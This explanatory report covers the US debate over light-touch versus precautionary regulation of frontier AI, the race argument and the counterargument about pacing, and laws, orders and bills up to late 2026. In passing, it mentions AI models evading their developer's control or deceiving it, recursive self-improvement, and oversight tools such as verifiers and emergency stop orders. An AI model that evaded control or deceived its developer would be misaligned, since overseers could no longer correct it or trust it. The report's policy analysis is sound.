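# Light-touch or precautionary AI regulation in the United States, and the argument that one developer's restraint is futile in a race

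## What do "light-touch" and "precautionary" regulation mean, and what is the race argument?

Light-touch and precautionary regulation are two ways to govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under light-touch regulation, a developer has few duties before it releases a model, and the public relies on existing law, voluntary standards and remedies after harm. Under precautionary regulation, a developer must meet certain duties before it trains or releases a model and show that the model is safe.

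By the autumn of 2026, the American debate over this choice had hardened. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described President Donald Trump as "all gas, no brakes", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported his call to leave AI "exactly where it is". In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged developers to slow down for safety. His rivals OpenAI and xAI backed him, according to *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* (White). Members of the new Congress also want heavier rules, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any such bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

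Much of the case for light-touch regulation rests on the race argument, the claim that a developer or country that holds back alone gives up its lead without making anyone safer.

### Four choices

Thierer (2014) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that technology policy divides over one "permission question", whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy something new. In practice, a law settles at least four questions, and it can be light-touch on one and strict on another.

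| Choice | Light-touch | Precautionary |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | A harm, or a breach of law that applies to everyone | The size or ability of the model, before anyone has suffered harm |
| When it applies | After release | Before training or release |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Whoever wants to restrict the model or seeks damages | The developer |
| Who enforces it | Courts, prosecutors, existing agencies | A body with the power to refuse permission |

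A precautionary rule has to identify dangerous models before anyone knows which ones are dangerous, so lawmakers use proxies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine state, international and corporate schemes up to June 2026. It finds that American bills mostly use the amount of computation in training, its cost, or the developer's revenue. The European Union sets lower thresholds and can also designate smaller models individually. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) proposes dropping the proxies altogether. He argues that fraud is the same offense whatever tool is used, so the law should allow innovation until it demonstrably causes harm and then apply existing general rules.

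*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes regulation by timing, classing licensing and pre-release testing as preventive and incident reporting as responsive. Liability is partly both, because a court compensates the victim afterwards but the prospect of paying makes a company careful beforehand. Prevention is worth most where harm cannot be undone or arrives too fast for a remedy, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Its weakness is that lawmakers have to guess the harm in advance, and they may well guess too broadly with a technology that has so many uses. Timing also determines who pays first. Preventive rules impose compliance costs on developers and then on their customers, whereas responsive rules leave victims to bear the loss until a court compensates them, if one ever does.

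When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Thierer puts it on those who want precaution, who must explain why experiments should stop. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)* puts it on developers, because they hold most of the information about their own products. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) doubts that anyone could meet that burden, because if developers with full access to their models cannot predict the failures, it is unclear how a government programme could certify a model as safe.

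Dickinson prefers enforcement by courts because they rule on known facts, between parties who each have a stake in arguing well. He expects specialist agencies to fall under the influence of the largest companies and their rules to become outdated. AEI adds that an established developer can absorb the cost of an approval scheme that would keep a startup out. But if developers must prove safety, somebody competent has to accept or reject the proof. The American precedents in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) include the Food and Drug Administration for medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Preemption means a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Such a rule could be strict or lax, and the dispute over preemption is also partly about who enforces.

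Few real proposals fit wholly in one column of the table. California's 2025 law on frontier models is precautionary in that it applies to large developers before any harm has occurred, but it requires them to publish their safety measures and lets them decide whether to release a model. An early New York bill went further and would have barred releases that posed "unreasonable" risks. At the federal level, according to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke in 2026 of releasing powerful models only after they had been "proven safe". The order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access.

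Regulating uses of AI instead of the models, as is often advised, is less light-touch than it sounds. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* observes that many use-based rules require paperwork before anyone has used the system. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI was one such rule. It put new duties on developers in advance, whereas courts usually find liability for discrimination after the fact.

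Many people who want regulation stop short of precaution in the strict sense. *Regulating AI (2026)*, a study of American state policy reports, found that the reports treated AI as inevitable and its risks as something to manage, and mostly left out the option of slowing or refusing it. Some people who worry about safety don't want licences either. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, stresses that developers need to keep monitoring and modifying a model after release, and that government approval up front could make people less vigilant about this.

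### Where the two ideas come from

The light-touch idea comes from American internet policy. *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published by the Clinton White House on 1 July 1997, held that the private sector should lead and that any necessary law should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". It argued that the technology moved so fast that rules would probably be out of date by the time legislators finished them. It made exceptions, such as for electronic payments, where it allowed that the market and self-regulation might not be enough. In a joint statement with Australia the following year, Clinton (1998) used the phrase itself, saying that governments should rely on a "light touch" when they had to regulate.

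Thierer later turned the policy into a general principle, "permissionless innovation", and drew his main evidence from the history of the internet. Until 1989 the rules prohibited commercial use of the network, and nobody could see what the ban had prevented until it was lifted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the White House's March 2026 proposals for a national AI law as a continuation of the same approach. The precedent is contested, though. A Washington Examiner opinion piece defending light-touch regulation complains that many advocates of heavy regulation consider the internet policy a mistake that should not be repeated.

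The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces it from the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of West German policy in the mid-1970s to the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982. The principle has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle (1998)*, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists drew up at a meeting in Wisconsin, is much stronger because it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. American statutes also contain some precautionary thinking, though they don't use the name. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires regulators to leave "an adequate margin of safety".

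The standard objection to precaution is that delay has risks too. Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle because "it leads in no direction at all." Both regulation and inaction can endanger people, so a rule against creating risks would forbid both. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a related point in 1988, which Reason magazine applies to AI. If trying new things becomes harder, existing hazards remain, including some that AI might have reduced through better medicines or safer cars. An article in Lawfare defends a narrower form of precaution. It argues that when a technology carries a nontrivial chance of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, policymakers may reasonably follow a "maximin" rule and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But people who accept this rule can still disagree about which outcome is worst, and someone who thinks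 that losing the AI race would itself be a catastrophe may still oppose delay.

### Four acts and two races

People who call for a developer to "stop" or "hold back" may have any of four acts in mind.

- **Training** is the computation that produces a model. What comes out is a set of weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Once they exist, a thief can copy them, which is why nearly all the schemes in the CSIS comparison require security measures.
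- **Internal deployment** is the developer's own use of the model, often for AI research, before or without public release. A rule that applies only at release does not touch it. The evaluation group METR put the concern into the title of a 2025 essay that Curl and Rozenshtein cite: *AI Models Can Be Dangerous Before Public Deployment*.
- **Release to customers** normally means access through an app or a paid connection. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so it can watch for misuse, limit who gets in, or withdraw the model. Release can also be partial, as with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026.
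- **Publishing the weights** creates an open-weight model, which anyone can run or alter and which the developer cannot call back. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the trade-off: open weights spread power more widely, but they make it harder to keep dangerous abilities from malicious users and harder to enforce any rule.

These acts affect competition in different ways. A developer that cancels a training run gives up capability. A developer that withholds a finished model from customers but lets its own researchers keep using it gives up revenue, and perhaps no capability. A developer that publishes its weights lets every rival use part of its work, though it may also gain users or goodwill.

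There are also two races. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI compete with each other for customers, staff and money, and the United States competes with China. The Trump administration mostly means the race with China when it speaks of winning. If Anthropic pauses and OpenAI does not, Anthropic loses ground in the company race, but the American position may hardly change. The remedies also differ, because Congress can bind every American developer at once but cannot bind Chinese ones. A federal safety rule therefore removes the problem of going first among American companies, but in the race with China it is still unilateral restraint, which means slowing, pausing or withholding by one party without a matching promise from its rivals.

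### The argument and the counterargument

The race argument, in a form that fits either race, runs as follows.

1. Rivals will not stop. If one developer or country slows, the others carry on at roughly the pace they would have kept anyway.
2. The lead matters. The lead is the time, in months, that a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. Whoever is ahead has more say over how the world uses the technology, and it is better for the present leader to have that say than for its closest follower.
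3. Restraint costs the lead. While the leader waits, the follower catches up.
4. So restraint alone does no good, because the dangerous capability arrives anyway, or does harm, because it arrives first in worse hands.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) applies the race argument to countries, saying that if regulation significantly slows the United States while other countries advance faster, leadership will move abroad and AI worldwide will get no safer.

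The claim that restraint does no good and the claim that it does harm need different support. The argument that restraint is futile assumes that rivals will not stop. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the danger comes from the capability existing anywhere and does not grow with each additional developer that has it. The argument that restraint is harmful also depends on the claims about the lead. Someone who thinks the top American companies are all about equally careful could believe that a pause by one of them would be futile but harmless, and still fear a pause by the whole country.

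The counterargument starts from race dynamics, the way competition changes what each developer or country finds worth doing, including how much risk it accepts.

1. Competition rewards speed. Testing and safeguards take time, and they often bring no advantage in the market.
2. Developers under pressure therefore cut into their safety margins, the testing, safeguards and spare time that separate what they do from what they believe would be dangerous.
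3. Thinner margins make a serious failure more likely whoever is ahead, and much of the damage falls on people outside the race.
4. Rivals hurry partly because they see others hurrying, so a change in one party's conduct, or a rule that binds them all, can change the pace of the rest.
5. So the race is itself a source of danger, and the remedy is pacing: deliberately slowing capability gains across all leading developers so that safety work can keep up. Restraint by one of them may help to bring that about.

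Many specialists share the worry about competition. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey ran over three rounds, and the experts could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. "Competitive dynamics", defined as a race between developers or state-like actors that makes unsafe releases more likely, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as usual, and below 10% with pragmatic mitigations. These figures are expert judgments rather than measured frequencies. Because the definition covers both kinds of race, the ratings also don't show whether the panel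 worried more about the one between developers or the one between state-like actors.

Curl and Rozenshtein accept that competition can lead developers to cut corners, but they note that with several developers, one may catch a problem another missed, and a single failure matters less.

The two arguments agree on more than the debate in Washington suggests. A supporter of pacing can accept that a developer that holds back loses its lead, and may want common rules for exactly that reason. The two sides disagree most about whether rivals respond to the leader. The race argument assumes rivals will keep their pace whatever the leader does, while the counterargument holds that their pace depends partly on the leader's actions. The answer may differ between a competitor in San Francisco, which is subject to the same Congress, and one in Beijing.

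## What rules does the United States have for advanced AI, and what is proposed?

Congress could bind every American developer with one law, but it has not yet passed one that sets safety duties for frontier models. Apart from export controls on advanced chips, the main binding rules for these developers come from the states. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's follow a year later. The federal government runs a voluntary scheme for testing the strongest models before release. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and many of them want to make independent testing compulsory. President Trump opposes this and could veto a bill that required it.

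### From the Biden order to the fight over state laws

The first federal duties on developers of advanced AI lasted little more than a year. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation. The order required developers to notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Developers also had to share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

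His own AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed on 23 July 2025. It directed agencies to remove rules that hindered AI and to consider a state's AI laws when they awarded discretionary funds. It also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The center had inherited this work from Biden's AI Safety Institute, and the testing remained voluntary. In August 2024, the institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release.

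With few federal rules left to remove, the dispute turned to state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters feared that developers would face fifty sets of rules. Opponents, who included many Republican state officials, objected that Congress would remove protections without replacing them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike this moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

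By November Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress left it out of the annual defense bill. Trump instead issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them. A president cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stay in force unless a court or Congress sets them aside. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department has since intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

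On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state laws on AI development with a national standard, which the order could not do. States could still apply general laws, such as those against fraud. The framework proposed very few federal rules to replace the state ones, and it advised Congress against creating a new AI regulator.

### What California and New York require

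California first tried a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have required yearly independent audits from 2026. For violations that caused harm or threatened public safety, a court could have imposed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones.

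Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that a law based on models' size and cost would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. Someone who favours precaution could share this objection to how the bill identified dangerous models.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which kept the computing threshold but dropped the ban on release. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It has five main requirements.

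- **A published safety framework.** A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects the weights and how it manages internal use. It must follow the framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
- **A report with each new model.** Every covered developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model by the time it deploys it. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and describe the part that outside evaluators played.
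- **Incident reports.** Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a theft of weights that leads to injury or a loss of control that does. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.
- **Reports on internal use.** Large developers must regularly send the same office a summary of the catastrophic risks they have found in using their own models.
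- **Protection for whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as when a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction or evades its developer's control. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties.

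New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 contained the ban on "unreasonable" risks described in the previous section. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing and revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

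Illinois also passed a bill on frontier models shortly before the federal proposals of June 2026, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

SB 53 requires a developer to keep its own promises but does not dictate what it must promise. A company under pressure from a rival can lawfully accept more risk than before if it rewrites its framework and publishes its reasons in time. The public would learn that the safety margin had shrunk, which might embarrass the company, but California could not order the company to restore it. However, the law requires OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all to publish, so none of them loses ground by being the only one to disclose its methods.

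### How the federal government came to test models

In the spring of 2026 the administration began to take the danger from frontier models more seriously. The immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit serious flaws in software. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the release of Mythos to selected organisations in April and OpenAI's announcement of its own cyber model effectively reshaped the administration's approach. Before that, as Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something*, officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and had concentrated on preempting state safety laws.

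Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on AI on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. In *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Mitchell (2026) links the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, sets out a voluntary procedure.

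1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on falls into this class.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
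4. The developer and the government together choose partners who will get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a review before release. The general public may have to wait longer. This sequence is meant to give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate this search for flaws and the distribution of repairs.

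None of the four steps lets the government refuse a release. Under Section 3(c) of the order, the scheme also cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The scheme is narrow in scope too, because the tests that decide whether a model is covered measure only cyber ability. A model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon, or for deceiving its developer. But the order is better aimed than the state laws in one respect, because it selects models by what they can do, which is roughly what Newsom found lacking in SB 1047.

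The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, and they finished it in August. On 4 August the White House met leading technology companies. The plan discussed there would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This would reduce the burden on small developers and academics, and cheaper models are usually less capable. But nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released, so if a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, a test before release would be most useful for models like these.

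CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, reported that the finished plan asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them to the public. The White House did not publish the framework, as CBS News noted in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still secret on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may also share models with foreign governments.

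Conner calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system, which seems to conflict with section 3(c). Both descriptions could be right, since section 3(c) concerns the law and Conner's description concerns how companies behave. A&O Shearman reads the order as an attempt to get much the same result as mandatory approval through voluntary participation. A company that sells to the government, or hopes for its help with chips and power plants, has reasons to accept an invitation that it could legally decline. But as long as the framework is secret and the threshold classified, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has ever delayed or changed a model because of it. If officials do have an informal veto, it lacks the protections of a licensing law, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

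### The bills in Congress

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined preemption of state laws, which the White House wanted, with federal duties for the largest developers. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a 269-page text that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks much like California's. They would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also included whistleblower protections and mandatory third-party audits (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *US Federal*, 2026). The audits would have been an important addition to the state model because someone other than the developer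 would check whether it kept its promises.

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still have regulated how people use or deploy one. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call points out that the text did not distinguish this from preempting them. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

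AI safety groups objected most to this part. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state protection into a federal ceiling. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. His position shows that the dispute over preemption has become distinct from the dispute over how strict the rules should be. A supporter of tough federal rules may oppose a bill that contains them if it stops states from responding to dangers Congress has not foreseen.

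On 23 July Obernolte introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier keeps the duties of those below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Representative Trahan.

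- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. They would also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, undergo a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use.
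- **Very large frontier developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal licence that continuously assesses their safety work.

The spending test would close a gap in the state laws. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and few customers could stay below California's $500 million revenue threshold for years. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would count as large once it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion. The minimum requirements matter even more, because a developer could no longer comply just by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

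The verifier judges whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The summary from Trahan's office defines this as risk mitigated enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. SB 1047's test was only whether the risk was unreasonable, although that can also involve weighing benefits. The verifier's judgment would depend heavily on which benefits count. A developer might well argue that keeping ahead of China is one of them, which would bring the race argument into the safety assessment. A company that hires its own verifier also creates an obvious conflict of interest. The bill tries to limit this by having the government license verifiers and by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on their independence.

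A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new ones. Violations could cost $10 million a day. If the developer challenged the order, the secretary would have to justify it at an expedited hearing, and a federal court could then review the decision.

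The FRONTIER Act is an unusual mixture of precautionary and light-touch rules. A very large developer would have to keep an outside expert satisfied before anyone has suffered harm. But it would not need approval before each release, and the government would bear the burden of proof when it wants to stop a model. The bill would also make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out some of the informal control that worries critics of the August framework.

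In return, states would lose the power to impose new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target and mentions no three-year limit. It also leaves out the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, a strange gap in a law that depends on the government hearing about problems inside companies.

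The Senate was meanwhile considering tougher rules. On 14 September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care, a familiar idea in American law, obliges a company to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm, and courts usually decide afterwards whether it did. The power to block a model applies before harm occurs, so the draft combined both kinds of regulation.

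Stricter rules also had support from both parties. A day later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. In September 2025 the two senators had proposed requiring developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them.

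The table compares the main measures on the four choices from the first section. It leaves out the Senate draft, whose triggers and procedure were still under negotiation.

| Measure and status | What triggers it | When it applies | Who bears the burden of proof | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order of 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Training above 10²⁶ operations | During development | Developer reports, but need not prove safety | Commerce Department |
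| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Before training and before release | Developer must rule out unreasonable risk, but the state must prove a violation in court | State attorney general and courts |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Training above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Before or at release, and during internal use | State must prove a breach | State attorney general |
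| RAISE Act, New York (in force from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | State must prove a breach | State attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| Order 14409 and the August framework (voluntary) | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Before release to trusted partners | Nobody | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act (draft of June 2026) | Frontier model; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Before and after release | Developer must undergo audits | State attorneys general keep a role |
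| FRONTIER Act (bill of July 2026, under revision) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with tiers by revenue and spending | During development, internal use and release | Developer must satisfy a verifier if very large; government must justify a stop | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general |

Only SB 1047 would have required the developer alone to decide, under threat of penalties, whether a model was safe enough to release. No measure in the table requires a developer to get government approval before training a model. Opponents of regulation who warn of a licensing regime are describing a possible future law, or perhaps how the August framework works informally.

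### After the midterms

The elections of November 2026 gave control of Congress to the Democrats, who want more of these duties but do not have enough seats to impose them. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote on 19 November that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass an ordinary AI bill. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators if all of them vote, so the Democrats would then need at least eleven Republican senators.

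Trump has given Democrats little reason to expect him to sign their AI bills. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Three days after the election, he offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. Democrats also do not have a single plan. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes Senate Democrats as still debating how best to put guardrails in place quickly.

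In his letter, Hickenlooper proposes a select committee on AI, support for independent evaluators, and measures against cyber and biological risks. He also asks the next majority leader to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously develop more capable successors. Such a ban would go well beyond any measure in the table, applying to a company's own research perhaps long before there was a product to test. Congress would first have to decide where ordinary use of AI in programming ends and recursive self-improvement begins. Schumer, whom Reuters described just after the election as the expected majority leader, has put more emphasis on protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies.

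In the House, the FRONTIER Act of July expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Her deputy chief of staff told Reuters that she would seek independent evaluation of leading models against safety standards, and a law clarifying that companies can be responsible when their AI systems act in harmful ways. Supporters of light-touch regulation ought to find the liability law easier to accept, at least in principle, because the remedies they rely on work poorly if nobody knows whom a victim can sue.

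Londono, of the Cato Institute, sees the veto as an opportunity. He argues that because Trump will reject anything heavy-handed, the new Congress has a reason to write a light-touch law that deals with the core concerns. Such a bargain would presumably give the White House preemption of state laws and the Democrats some form of mandatory testing. The FRONTIER Act is already close to that. But many of the safety advocates who most want testing would rather keep the state laws than trade them for it, and Democrats no longer need to rush into a deal while their opponents control the committees.

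Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but think the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Oversight does not require the president's signature, and from January Democratic committee chairs can call executives to testify and demand documents. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats, who were in the minority and could only request answers, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security and about cases in which AI tools did things their designers had not intended.

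Two routes could lead to a binding federal law while Trump is in office. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that must pass every year, which would make them harder to veto. He also thought a crisis might create enough support to overcome the president's opposition. In a Reuters poll published in October, most voters already wanted the government to write new rules for AI. If neither happens, the states will keep setting the binding rules. New York's law takes effect two days before the new Congress begins.

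## Why would releasing models quickly preserve a national lead?

Officials and investors who resist safety duties for frontier models mostly cite competition with China. When Trump postponed signing the first version of his testing order in May 2026, he told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). That draft would reportedly have asked developers to share a model with the government up to 90 days before release. The order he signed in June cut this to 30 days (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*). Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

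Neither version would have stopped anyone from training a model. A model under review has already been built, so the review itself does not reduce its developer's technical lead over Chinese laboratories. Advocates of quick release therefore have to show not only that China is close behind, but also that delaying one model's release slows development of the next, or that reaching the market first is valuable in itself.

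Supporters of light-touch regulation argue that releasing a model brings in revenue, which pays for the computing power to train the next one. Customers also find faults and supply data that help improve the models. In the supporters' view, early products set standards because foreign companies and governments build on whatever they adopt first. They also say that the abilities of commercial models carry over to defence and cybersecurity.

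### Who makes the argument

The White House makes this argument in its most general form. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), holds that the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if America is to keep its lead. In his December 2025 order on state laws, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump repeated that companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. His June 2026 order, also in the Federal Register, went further and credited the country's lead partly to its refusal to overregulate, along with the talent of its industry. He offered no evidence for this. American companies also led in 2023 and 2024, while Biden's reporting duties were in force, although those duties were too light for this to be much evidence about heavier ones.

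David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has made at least two arguments. In January he worried about the number of rules, saying in Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) that if the states had 1,200 AI laws, "we could lose the AI race". His figure is close to the 1,208 bills that states introduced in 2025. They enacted 145, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026).

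By July, Sacks was arguing against requiring approval before models are released. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding. Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" and that "this is how you lose the AI race", quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

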